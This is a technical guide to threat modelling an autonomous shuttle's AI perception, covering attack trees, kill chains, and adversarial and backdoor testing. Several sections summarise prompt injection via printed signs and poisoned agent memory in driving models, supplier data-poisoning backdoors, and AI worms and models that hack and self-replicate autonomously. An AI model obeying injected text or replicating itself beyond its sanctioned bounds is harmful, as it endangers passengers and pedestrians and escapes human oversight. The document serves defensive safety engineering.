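| Limitation | Meaning | Hazard | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The network fails on data unlike its training data | It misses an object in unfamiliar conditions | An attacker puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car |
| Efficiency | The network needs a lot of computing power | The car brakes or steers too late | Flickering lights slow perception down |
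| Explainability | Engineers cannot trace how it reaches an output | Faults stay hidden during operation | An attacker causes errors that nobody can trace |
| Plausibility | It can be confident in impossible outputs | A false obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre | An attacker inserts objects with unrealistic shapes |
| Robustness | Small changes to the input change the output | A crafted input causes a missed object | A sticker makes the network see a vehicle as empty road |

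The study lists six assets and keeps three: the integrity of sensor data, the behaviour of the network, and the perception outputs. It excludes the runtime environment, the configuration and calibration data, and the model update and training pipeline, on the grounds that the five limitations don't directly affect them. But one of its threats is an attacker uploading manipulated images to the training set, which is an attack on the training pipeline. The shuttle's team needs to include the pipeline because the umbrella attack happens there.

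The study's risk table omits another threat, an attacker who makes the network report pedestrians floating in the air. The study identifies ten threats, but the table lists only nine. Numbering each threat and using the same numbers in every later table would prevent this.

The central claim is that one weakness can produce both a hazard and a threat. The workflow has analysts look for both under every limitation, so it isn't surprising that they found both. The robustness row is especially weak support because its hazard already involves a crafted adversarial input, an attack that HARA by itself would not cover. A hazard caused by sun glare or a dirty lens would have been a better test.

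Recent experiments on driving models give the claim some independent support. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested several models with a stopped vehicle ahead. Senna chose to slow down and stop in 12 per cent of cases both with and without the vehicle, although it frequently described the vehicle in its output. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) found a similar gap in Nvidia's Alpamayo models, which correctly reasoned that the car should slow down but in most cases did not slow enough to avoid a collision. This is a hazard because no attacker is involved. It would become a threat if someone who knew about the weakness deliberately stopped a car in the shuttle's path.

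By the same reasoning, the claim holds only when ordinary traffic and an attacker can both produce the input that triggers the failure. A backdoor triggered by one particular sticker will almost never cause an accident by chance, and no malfunction results in a stolen signing key. A team that derived its threats only from its hazards would miss both.

The study also describes some threats inconsistently across its tables. One begins as an attacker deliberately putting a previously unseen object in front of the car. The risk table omits the attacker and lists the threat as "Unseen object causes model failure", with medium feasibility because it is a "rare input". Rarity helps to show how often the car will meet the object by chance, but an attacker can supply the object at will. For example, a sofa that falls off a lorry is a hazard, but it is a threat if someone learns that the network misses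 sofas and leaves one just beyond a bend. The feasibility of that attack depends on whether the attacker can find out about the weakness, get a sofa and place it unnoticed, not on how often sofas fall off lorries.

A simple check is to delete the attacker from the entry. If the entry still makes sense and its rating doesn't change, it belongs in the hazard analysis. The paper acknowledges that its risk levels are its authors' own judgement, made without incident data or a panel of experts, and it considers only cameras. Its workflow is still a good reason for the safety and security teams to share one description of the system, as long as each team keeps its own list.

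### Vehicles that reason with language

A vision-language model can read text in its surroundings, which gives an attacker a new way to influence a vehicle's decisions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested printed signs containing instructions for such models. The attacker cannot touch the vehicle or its software, but can query the same model and knows its task and standing instructions. The method searches for wording and an appearance that make a sign work across many images.

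In one experiment, the model had to choose a driving action from street images that had not been used to prepare the attack. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the attacker's intended action in 82 per cent of cases with the sign and 2 per cent without it. InternVL, an open model, did so in 51 per cent of cases with the sign and 33 per cent without it. Because InternVL often gave the wrong answer without an attack, the sign does not account for all of the 51 per cent.

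The team then put a small robotic car behind another one, where the correct decision was to stop.

| Position of the printed sign | GPT-4o chose to proceed | InternVL chose to proceed |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4% | 17% |
| On the vehicle ahead | 88% | 54% |
| Beside the route | 93% | 42% |

GPT-4o's response mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but treated the sign as a suggestion that it was safe to do so. In one driving scene, a sign reading "Proceed" failed until the researchers changed its colours. These results come from older models and a small car, so they don't show how often the attack would succeed on a current vehicle. They do justify including such signs on the threat list, particularly since the attacker doesn't have to hack any software (UC Santa Cruz, 2026).

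Distance limits the attack. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports success above 80 per cent in physical tests, at distances including one to five metres. It found that text must be larger to work from further away. At 20 kilometres per hour, the shuttle covers five metres in 0.9 seconds, so a small sign may come into range too late to have much effect unless the shuttle has already stopped, for example at a crossing.

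The effect of a sign also depends on which output controls the vehicle. In the robotic car, the model's written command decided whether the car moved. In a model like Alpamayo, where the stated reasoning and the planned path can disagree, a sign might change the explanation without affecting the driving. The team should therefore test the planned path as well as the text.

An attack can cause damage without causing a collision. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long, which threatens availability. *Beyond Crash* (2026) studies attackers who hijack a driving model while the vehicle appears to drive normally. For a passenger shuttle, this suggests a damage scenario in which people are taken somewhere they did not choose to go.

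Attackers can also insert instructions into the data an AI system processes. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) identifies compromised cloud services, manipulated voice commands and third-party navigation software as possible routes into a driving model's prompt. Using injected text, *PINA* (2026) succeeded in 75 per cent of attacks on an indoor navigation agent and all attacks on an outdoor one. *ReasonBreak* (2026) considers a much weaker attacker, who can only change capitalisation, scramble words or add stray characters. A faulty speech interface could garble text in similar ways, so this weakness also belongs in both the safety and security analyses.

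*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) examines vehicles in which language-model agents store preferences and pursue goals. In the proposed design, a personal agent interprets what the passenger wants, and a driving strategy agent proposes how to drive. A fixed set of rules then rejects physically unsafe proposals. The paper examines how 15 threats from OWASP, a software-security foundation, apply to this design. These threats include poisoned memory, forged identities and false messages between agents.

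Two of these threats were tested on agents built with the model Llama 3.1. In the first test, a note was added to the personal agent's memory that the vehicle should not exceed about 45 kilometres per hour because of minor internal issues. Over eight scenarios, target speeds fell from 80–90 to 30–60 kilometres per hour. In the second test, a false roadside message announced lower speed limits. One target speed fell from about 90 to 36 kilometres per hour, and another, in a residential street, fell from 45 to 9.

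The safety rules allowed all of these speeds because they were within physical limits. This is a gap in the rules, since a vehicle travelling at 36 kilometres per hour on a fast road may be hit from behind. The false message differs from the poisoned memory because a vehicle should obey a genuine temporary limit. The weakness in the message case is that the vehicle cannot tell who sent it, which is an ordinary spoofing problem. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that their analysis assumes a clean separation between the agents, which real systems may not have.

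### The shuttle's threat table

The shuttle has no language model at present. The team's first list contains eight threat scenarios.

| No. | Asset and property | Damage scenario | Threat scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Detected objects: integrity | The shuttle enters a junction without stopping and hits a cyclist | A local resident puts stickers on a stop sign, and the network reads it as a different sign |
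| T2 | Detected objects: integrity | The shuttle brakes hard and standing passengers fall | A vandal puts a pattern on a wall at a bend, and the network detects an obstacle |
| T3 | Satellite position: integrity | The shuttle leaves its lane and hits an oncoming car | Someone near the route transmits counterfeit satellite signals |
| T4 | Satellite position: availability | The shuttle stops on a level crossing | Someone jams the satellite signal as the shuttle approaches |
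| T5 | Labels: integrity | Shuttles hit people carrying large umbrellas | An intruder with a contractor's password relabels them as background |
| T6 | Pre-trained network: integrity | A shuttle hits a person standing beside a chosen symbol | An employee of the model supplier plants a backdoor, and an accomplice displays the symbol |
| T7 | Trained weights: confidentiality | A shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian | A thief copies the weights from a scrapped shuttle and uses them to design an evasion attack |
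| T8 | Signing keys: confidentiality | Many shuttles miss obstacles on the same day | A criminal group steals a signing key and distributes an altered network |

STRIDE and a data-flow diagram would probably help the team identify the jammed signal, the false position and the stolen key. The NIST taxonomy is more likely to help them identify the backdoor and the use of stolen weights to prepare another attack.

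Experiments provide good evidence that an altered road sign, such as a stop sign, can mislead an AI system. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an average attack success rate of 83.3 per cent in physical tests, and up to 97 per cent against the sign recognition in two production vehicles. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two printed bars covered about 19 per cent of a speed-limit sign. Four networks, each tested at four distances, misread the sign in 10 of the 16 cases. With the study's defence, the number of misreadings fell to four. All the photographs were taken within five metres, so the results are only weak evidence about vehicles that have to recognise a sign from much further away.

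If the digital map also contains the stop line and the planner follows whichever source is stricter, the shuttle will stop even when it misreads the sign. The team should keep the threat on the list and record both conditions as assumptions, because a later design might rely on the camera alone.

If the manufacturer adds a vision-language model for rare scenes, the team needs to add at least one more threat to its list. Someone could hold up a printed instruction while the shuttle waits at a crossing and cause it to drive off among the pedestrians.

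### Judging whether the list is complete enough

Nobody can prove that a threat list is complete, but the team can check whether it has considered every asset against every security property. Ten assets and three properties make a grid of 30 cells. The eight threats fill only seven of them, and four assets have no threats: the digital map, the fleet recordings and test images, the training pipeline, and the event logs. Each empty cell needs either a threat or a written reason for having none. One line is enough for the confidentiality of a map that anyone can buy. The integrity of the test images needs careful analysis, because altered images could hide the fact that a network is dangerous.

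The team should then go through the threats in the annex to Regulation 155, the attack classes in the NIST taxonomy and the ATLAS techniques, and note where each one appears in its own list or why it doesn't apply. For each damage scenario, it should also ask whether anyone else could cause it by another route.

Two analysts who work separately can roughly estimate how many threats they have both missed. Suppose one finds 20 threats and the other 15, with 12 in common. The second analyst has found 60 per cent of the first one's threats. If she has found the same share of all threats, there are about 25. Together they have found 23, so about two remain. The estimate will be too low if both used the same catalogue or have the same training, because they will tend to overlook the same threats. It is better to pair a machine-learning engineer with someone who knows vehicle networks, and to ask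 the operator's staff what people already do to the shuttles.

The list will also go out of date. Czekster warns that a threat model may be obsolete by the time someone finishes updating it, and that organisations rarely share theirs, partly for fear of helping attackers. The shuttle's team therefore can't count on learning from another manufacturer's list. It should review its own list whenever it changes a sensor, a supplier or the type of model, and whenever researchers publish an attack on a component similar to one in the shuttle.

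## Tracing an attack stage by stage

For each threat scenario, the shuttle team now works out the attack path, the steps from the attacker's first move to the harm. At every step the attacker needs something, such as a password or ten minutes unobserved at a road sign. The attacker can fail at any step, and most steps leave a trace. Dividing the attack into stages therefore gives the defender several chances to stop it before the shuttle fails to brake.

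### The kill chain

The best-known set of stages is the kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted from military targeting to computer intrusions. It has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker chooses a target and studies it.
2. Weaponization: the attacker combines remote-access software with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw.
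3. Delivery: the attacker gets this package to the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the package runs.
5. Installation: the remote-access software settles on the machine.
6. Command and control: the software contacts the attacker and receives instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals or alters data, or moves on to another machine.

The attacker has to complete every stage, so blocking any one of them stops the attack. Hutchins and colleagues add that attackers reuse their tools. In their example, defenders block a delivery in December and discover a new exploit in the process. The attacker returns in March with the same exploit and a new delivery method that gets past December's block, but a defence at another stage still stops the attack. A defender who catches an intrusion late should assume that the earlier stages succeeded and work backwards to find out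 how.

*The AI-Based Cyber Threat Landscape* (Kaloudi and Li, 2020) mapped 11 published cases of AI-assisted attack to these seven stages. Other researchers later modified the chain. *The Emerging Threat of Ai-driven Cyber Attacks* (Guembe, Azeta and colleagues, 2022) uses six stages, and *Security-Informed Safety Analysis of Autonomous Transport Systems Considering AI-Powered Cyberattacks and Protection* (2023) uses five. The five-stage version is usually attributed to Kaloudi and Li, although they kept all seven.

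| Stage | How an attacker can use AI |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Profile targets and predict where their software is weak |
| Access and penetration | Guess passwords and write convincing fraudulent messages |
| Delivery | Disguise malicious software so that scanners miss it |
| Exploitation | Find further flaws and move between machines |
| Command and control | Run malware that learns from its surroundings and hides its contact with the attacker |

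Guembe and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the AI techniques in 46 papers belonged to the access and penetration stage. Most of the attacks they list at that stage are programs that solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, so the figure is weak evidence about vehicles. The five-stage version also omits the "actions on objectives" stage. For a shuttle, that is the stage in which someone gets hurt, so the team should restore it.

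### Attack trees

A kill chain describes one route, but an attacker who fails on it may try another. An attack tree, which Kaloudi and Li trace to the security expert Bruce Schneier in 1999, sets out the alternatives. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below are ways of reaching it. The attacker needs only one of the items under an OR branch but all of the items under an AND branch.

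Suppose the team draws a tree for an attack on the whole fleet and estimates the attacker's working days for each step:

- The fleet installs an altered network (OR)
  - Alter the network before the manufacturer signs it (AND)
    - Break into the training server: 20 days
    - Make a change that passes the release tests: 30 days
  - Distribute an altered network with a valid signature (AND)
    - Obtain use of the signing key (OR)
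      - Copy the key from the signing server: 60 days
      - Bribe an employee who can sign: 25 days
    - Break into the update server: 15 days
    - Prepare the altered network: 5 days

The team adds the days under an AND branch and takes the smallest figure under an OR branch. The training server route takes 50 days. The signing route takes 25 + 15 + 5 = 45 days, so it is the shortest. If the manufacturer requires several employees to approve each signature and bribery stops being practical, the signing route takes 80 days. The attack as a whole then takes only five days longer, because the attacker can switch to the training server.

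Feasibility ratings combine in a similar way. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) notes that ISO/SAE 21434 gives the example of taking the highest rating when several paths lead to the same threat scenario, which amounts to an OR branch. Under an AND branch, the path can't be easier than its hardest step. Teams sometimes multiply probabilities instead, so three steps that each have an even chance of success give a one-in-eight chance overall. This assumes the steps are independent, but they often aren't, since one stolen administrator password may open both the training server and the update server.

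An attack tree can become too large to analyse. Breier and Hou propose setting aside a sophisticated path when a simpler one makes it irrelevant, based on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment each requires. Once the team has closed the simpler path, it has to add the sophisticated one back to the analysis.

### An altered road sign

In the first threat on the team's list, a local resident puts stickers on a stop sign and the shuttle enters a junction without stopping.

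| Step | What the attacker needs | What the defender can observe | How the defender can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a sign | Knowledge of the route | Almost nothing, because the route is public | Store stop lines in the map so that no junction depends on a sign alone |
| Prepare the stickers | A similar network to try them on, or a stolen copy of the shuttle's | Usually nothing | Keep the weights secret and test the network on altered signs |
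| Attach them | A few minutes at the sign | The altered sign, visible to staff and residents | Inspect and clean signs along the route |
| Wait for a misreading | Suitable light, distance and angle | A reading that conflicts with the map or with earlier trips | Have the planner follow the stricter source |
| Cause a collision | A cyclist crossing at that moment | A shuttle that crosses a stop line without slowing | Detect the cyclist and brake |

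The attacker delivers the stickers on foot, without breaking into a network, installing anything on a computer or using a command channel. The stickers affect every shuttle that passes until someone removes them, and the attacker does not need to be there when a shuttle arrives.

Hutchins and colleagues match their stages with measures such as firewalls, patches and intrusion detection, which deal with programs and network traffic. The shuttle's team could have one of these measures at every stage and still have no protection against the stickers. Kaloudi and Li deliberately leave out attacks that use crafted inputs, because they study AI as a weapon, and in these attacks it is the target. The five-stage version includes "AI model manipulation", but under access and penetration, where an analyst would expect a break-in. For attacks on perception, the team should write its own physical stages,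 as in the table, and can look up how attackers might prepare such an attack in the ATLAS catalogue.

The manufacturer can see little of the attack's early steps. The best opportunities to catch it come once the altered sign is in the street, and the cheapest way may be to rely on a depot worker who knows what the signs on the route should look like.

### Poisoned training data from a supplier

In the backdoor threat, an employee of the model supplier adds training images of streets in which people next to a chosen symbol have no label. The manufacturer trains the resulting network further on fleet recordings and installs it in the shuttles.

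| Step | What the attacker needs | What the defender can observe | How the defender can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the data | Permission to edit the supplier's dataset | Edits in the log; many unlabelled people near one symbol | Have a second person at the supplier review changes |
| Get the network delivered | Enough altered images for the network to learn the behaviour | Normal accuracy, so very little | Refuse a network without a record of where its data came from |
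| Get through further training and release | A behaviour that survives the manufacturer's own training | Little, unless the test images contain the symbol | Test for backdoors before and after further training |
| Display the symbol | An accomplice on the route | Missed pedestrians at places that share a symbol | Brake for lidar obstacles that the network didn't report; withdraw the network |

Kaloudi and Li quote the security specialist Patrick Reidy as saying that the kill chain does not quite work for insiders. The supplier's employee already has access, and each edit looks like ordinary work. Defenders also have no command channel to detect, because the symbol serves as the command and reaches the network through the camera.

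Long delays between stages can also make the attack harder to investigate. The employee might alter the data in January, the manufacturer might release the network in June, and the accomplice might display the symbol in November. A supplier that deletes its logs after six months will have lost the evidence by then. The contract should require the supplier to keep these logs for as long as any network trained on the data is in service. Finding the altered images before training is also much easier than searching a finished network for an unknown trigger.

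### Entry through a remote service

A shuttle operator may use a website or app to check the fleet's batteries, open doors and send vehicles back to the depot. An intruder who takes over this service may be able to reach the vehicles from anywhere.

In 2015, researchers remotely entered a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system and interfered with driving functions, after which Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). Attackers now have more routes outside the car. Researchers in Gothenburg compared 413 vulnerabilities reported in automotive software between 2022 and 2024 with those of the previous decade and found a shift from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services connected to it (University of Gothenburg, 2026, *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car*). More than a third of the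 vulnerabilities came from external apps, websites and cloud services (McRae, 2026, *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*).

| Step | What the attacker needs | What the defender can observe | How the defender can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the service | The public app or website | Unusual requests | Remove functions that nobody uses |
| Enter it | A software flaw or an employee's password | Logins at odd times or from new places | Patch the service and require a second proof of identity |
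| Reach a shuttle | A function that sends commands to vehicles | Commands that no member of staff requested | Let the shuttle accept only a short list of authenticated commands |
| Cross to the driving computers | A connection between the modem and the driving network | Messages of a kind the modem never normally sends | Separate the two networks with a gateway |
| Keep control | A channel back to the attacker | Traffic to an unknown server | Block unapproved destinations |
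| Delete a pedestrian from the object list | Knowledge of the message format | Lidar returns with no matching object | Authenticate the messages; enter a minimal-risk condition if the check fails |

The kill chain fits this attack well because each stage has a counterpart in it. The attack also has the widest reach, since the service is connected to every shuttle, while an altered sign affects only one junction. It isn't among the eight threats on the team's first list, so they should add it as a ninth.

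Maintenance functions deserve particular attention because an attacker who can use a diagnostic command has little reason to break the encryption. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on automotive components and found that seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, while only four attacked a cryptographic computation. They chose studies relevant to hardware attacks, so these proportions may not hold for remote intrusions.

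### What AI has changed for attackers

AI now helps attackers at most stages of an intrusion. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which describes misuse of the company's Claude models, concludes that AI poses a greater danger across the whole kill chain than in writing exploits alone. Attackers can work faster, on more targets and with fewer resources.

The clearest measurements come from research on worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of exploits, so patching the flaws they target stops it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to devise a separate attack for each machine. The model runs on infected computers that have a graphics processor, and infected devices without one send their queries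 to those computers.

The researchers released the worm 15 times in an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. In seven days it gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The researchers had planted common vulnerabilities in the machines, so the experiment measured how well the worm exploits existing flaws. Real networks may have fewer of them.

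The worm also read published advisories and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only after its model's training had ended. WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. Guan and colleagues expect an AI worm to be able to act within days of a flaw's disclosure. If the shuttle's manufacturer needs six weeks to test and distribute a fix, the fleet could be exposed for most of that time.

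Attackers also need less skill. The model in the experiment was small enough to run on a single graphics processor. On their own, such models write faulty code and lose track of passwords they have found, so the researchers built software that gives the model the right information at each step. Building it took expertise, but using a copy would take much less, so the researchers have withheld it. Withholding it may not delay others for long. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that every model that broke into a machine and copied itself in its experiments is publicly available. An attacker can run such a model on stolen computers, where no AI company can refuse the requests or close the account.

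Smaller devices may soon be able to host these worms too. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic tested models for devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the replication steps but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, and the researchers projected that small models would match them by the end of 2026.

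The evidence for cars and drones is much weaker. The Vietnamese car magazine AutoPro reports in *AI ngày càng giỏi, ô tô càng dễ bị hack* (2026) that Japanese carmakers have warned that AI could help hackers find flaws in vehicles. In Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior* (2026), a security expert discusses how AI worms could threaten cars and drones. These are only warnings, whereas the experiments used office machines and household devices. Estimates of the general danger are also rough. In a small expert survey, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* found that the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if such capabilities were widely available.

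A worm could plausibly reach the shuttle through the operator's office network, then a depot computer that connects to vehicles for diagnostics. It would still need a flaw or a permitted command to cross to the driving computers. Once there, even without steering the vehicle, it could slow the detection of pedestrians if it ran a language model on the powerful processors that the perception network uses. The team should therefore trace this path as a threat to availability as well as integrity.

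AI changes the other two attacks less. It can help design stickers or doctor images, but the sticker attack still requires a person to go to the sign, and the poisoning attack still requires access to the supplier's data and an accomplice on the route. So when the team estimates how easy each attack is, it should review the remote entry first and most often.

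## Finding and testing vulnerabilities

Each attack path depends on weaknesses that the shuttle may not have, so the team now has to check for them. It starts with cheap tests that need only documents and a computer, and runs the expensive tests on a closed road after it has corrected the obvious faults.

### Five stages of testing

| Stage | What the testers do | What they might find in the shuttle |
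|---|---|---|
| Design and data review | Read the design, trace the origin of each dataset and check labels | A labelling tool that keeps no record of edits |
| Software scan | Compare every program and library with lists of known vulnerabilities | An outdated image library that lets a crafted file run code |
| Model alone | Attack the perception network on a workstation | Stickers that make the network misread a stop sign |
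| Full driving system | Run the network together with tracking, planning and control, mostly in simulation | A brief false obstacle that triggers hard braking |
| Physical world | Put altered signs and other objects in front of a real shuttle on a closed road | Stickers that work on a screen but fail in evening light |

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) provides a useful checklist for finding vulnerabilities. It divides a vision system into three surfaces that an attacker can reach (data, model and input) and describes eight kinds of attack on them. Reviewers should also compare groups within the data, because a small random sample of labels will probably miss a targeted change. If one contractor left 30 per cent of people with umbrellas unlabelled and the others left 1 per cent, the difference would be obvious.

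The software scan has to include the machine-learning tools. Some common file formats for trained networks can carry program code that runs when an engineer opens the file, so the team should scan every network from the model supplier before loading it. The team also needs to repeat the software scan whenever the vulnerability lists change, since AI now helps attackers exploit newly published flaws within days.

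Little research exists on how to audit a system with several AI components. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe two approaches. Testers can examine each model separately and then combine the models step by step, or they can test the whole system first and look at individual models only if it fails. The second approach saves work, but it can hide a weakness. If the shuttle stops at a junction because the map contains the stop line, the whole system passes even though the network misreads the sign.

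### Auditing the model

The same review proposes an audit with three criteria. The auditor checks the model's design, including which data and defences the engineers chose and why. The auditor also attacks the model to measure its robustness within the system, and tests whether the defences are sound.

Before attacking, the auditor has to decide how much access to the model to assume, how far an attacker may change the input, and how much computing power to use.

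The auditor needs white-box access to the neural network, including its parameters, even if most attackers would not have it. With the parameters, an auditor can calculate which changes to an image would do the most harm. A black-box tester has to search by trial and error, so 10,000 failed attempts could mean that the network is robust or that the search was poor. White-box tests also cover the case where an attacker has stolen the weights. Because white-box access reveals the manufacturer's secrets, Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend giving it confidentially to a trustworthy, independent third party.

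White-box attacks can give false reassurance if the auditor does not tailor them to the model, because some defences disrupt the calculation that guides the attack without removing the weakness. Two checks help to detect this. The attack should succeed more often as the auditor permits larger changes to the input, and very large changes should reduce the network's accuracy to the level of guessing. If either check fails, the auditor should suspect a flaw in the attack before concluding that the network is robust.

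Researchers usually limit changes to the image with a measure called a norm. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, so a low limit allows a few strong marks, like graffiti. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a low limit allows faint changes across the whole image. Researchers have not agreed on which norm suits vehicles. For the stop-sign threat, the team could set a more practical limit, such as stickers in printable colours that cover at most a fifth of the sign and leave it readable to a person.

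The amount of computing used in an audit also affects what it means to find no weaknesses. An exhaustive search is possible in principle but impractical, so the auditor has to weigh running time against the chance of finding something and record the choice. The audit should include both targeted attacks, which try to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as reading a stop sign as "yield", and untargeted ones, which succeed if it gives any answer other than "stop". Targeted attacks are harder to carry out and transfer less well to unfamiliar models, but they can do more harm.

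The manufacturer should not know the exact attacks in advance, or its engineers may train the network to withstand those particular attacks. Keeping them secret is difficult in practice because there are few ready-made attacks to choose from. At the end of 2023, the largest toolkit in the review, ART, contained 41 evasion attacks, and most toolkits focused on images and offered much less for lidar. An auditor can program further attacks from research papers, but programming mistakes can make a weak network look strong.

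### Scanning for backdoors

A backdoor scan looks for a hidden trigger in a trained network. One common method searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network give almost any image a particular label, and repeats the search for every label. If a tiny patch is enough to produce "background" but every other label needs a much larger one, the network may contain a backdoor.

Such a scan relies on assumptions about the trigger, so it may miss one made of several ordinary objects or one that works only in rain. The backdoor on the shuttle's threat list removes only a person standing beside a symbol, so a scan that looks for changes to the label of a whole image could miss it too. Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider reliable detection an open research question and suggest using several methods with different assumptions.

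Some designs, such as supernets, make the search much larger. A supernet is a large network from which a vehicle can select smaller ones, depending on the accuracy and speed it needs. Georgia Tech (2026) reports that checking a supernet for a backdoor called VillainNet would take 66 times the usual computing power and time, which the researchers consider infeasible.

A clean scan may prove little. Suppose the team thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the supplier's network has a backdoor. If the scan finds 70 per cent of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean result reduces that chance to about 0.3 per cent. But researchers measure detection rates on backdoors they planted themselves. If the supplier's employee had the same scanner and adjusted the backdoor until the scan came back clean, the chance would still be about 1 per cent.

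The team can at least check that its scanner works on this type of network. It can plant a backdoor in a copy of the network, so that the copy fails to detect a pedestrian when a certain symbol is present, and see whether the scanner finds it. If the scanner misses the planted backdoor, a clean scan of the supplier's network is no evidence that the network is free of backdoors.

### Four levels of concreteness

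Fernández Llorca and colleagues grade the evidence for an attack by how close it comes to real traffic.

| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | A flaw in a type of AI that vehicles use, shown on an unrelated task | The network type misidentifies faces |
| II | The flaw shown on a driving task | The network misreads photographs of altered stop signs |
| III | The flaw shown in a vehicle or similar testbed | A test shuttle misreads an altered sign on a closed road |
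| IV | A reported flaw that affects a vehicle on the road | A shuttle in service ignores a stop sign because of stickers |

An attack can first appear at level III or IV, so a lack of earlier laboratory work is no protection. In the 2024 review, most of the evasion attacks and all but one of the poisoning attacks were at level II. The remaining poisoning attack was a backdoor in lane detection that researchers tried on a small testbed vehicle. The few incidents on real roads were probably accidents.

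*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported a Level III attack before the review, with consistent success against a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. Since the review, researchers have tested adversarial signs on several production cars, attacked lidar on a moving car and misled commercial stereo cameras. All of these were research experiments, so they do not show that anyone has attacked a vehicle in service.

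### From the network to the driving system

An attack that usually fools a neural network may have no effect on the vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70 per cent of the time but failed once the researchers added tracking, planning and control. The paper therefore argues for closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's response changes what its sensors receive next.

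Tracking software links detections in successive frames and keeps tracking an object for a short time if the network misses it. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian in 70 per cent of frames, and the tracker drops her only after ten misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance that she is hidden in all of any given ten successive frames is about 3 per cent. In practice misses tend to cluster, because a pattern that works at 12 metres will probably work at 11. The team should therefore measure the longest gap in detection as well as the average detection rate.

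*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) uses the driving simulator CARLA to examine how far an attack gets when the attacker falsifies some of the sensor data that vehicles share. In successful attacks, a non-existent car cutting in made the victim vehicle slow from at least 22 to 18 kilometres per hour on a clear road, and hiding a vehicle ahead led to collisions at 13.5 and 12.3 kilometres per hour. In one failed attack, the tracker absorbed almost all of a small shift in position. In another, the perception and prediction systems accepted the false car, but it stayed too far ahead for the planner to react. An attack that altered only every second frame also failed when the hidden vehicle reappeared in an unaltered frame.

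Sensor fusion helps if another sensor can correct the error. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, traces how removing an object from lidar data can lead to a collision. This requires lidar to dominate the fusion and the attack to continue without interruption while the vehicle is close to the object. If the shuttle's planner brakes for anything that either the camera or the lidar reports, an attacker must deceive both to hide a pedestrian. The same rule makes false obstacles easier to create, since deceiving one sensor is enough. Fusion also helps less if the false data agree with the other sensor's data. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that keeps false lidar points consistent with the camera image. Other researchers evaluated it on five models with three kinds of fusion.

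Distance often limits attacks on cameras. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) tested a poster placed on the road to make a camera-based system detect an object that isn't there. On one set of driving images, it worked best at 9 to 10 metres. Closer up, the camera could not see the whole poster, and from further away the poster covered too little of the image. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) also found that altered signs became less effective with distance, but it used A4 prints. A full-size sign might work from further away, so the team should not treat the distances in such a study as safe limits.

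Lighting can make an attack succeed or fail. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and a classifier read it as 80. In another, reflective patches misled sign recognition only when headlights lit them at night. A team that tests only during the day would miss the second attack.

Simulation lets the team vary all these conditions cheaply, but it can make an attack look more effective than it is. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car fooled three families of networks in 66 to 73 per cent of cases. These rates were lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that connects simulated scenes to physical vehicles, which may narrow this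 gap before the team hires a test track.

None of these obstacles stops every attack. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Fujitsu, quoted in Dirt Legal's *Breaking News*, say driver-assistance systems lost objects near flashing emergency lights despite using trackers. An attacker may also adjust to the victim. In *Beyond Crash*, the attacker's car drives ahead of the victim, estimates the victim's position and keeps changing the pattern it displays. This brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes.

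### Published sign attacks on four commercial cars

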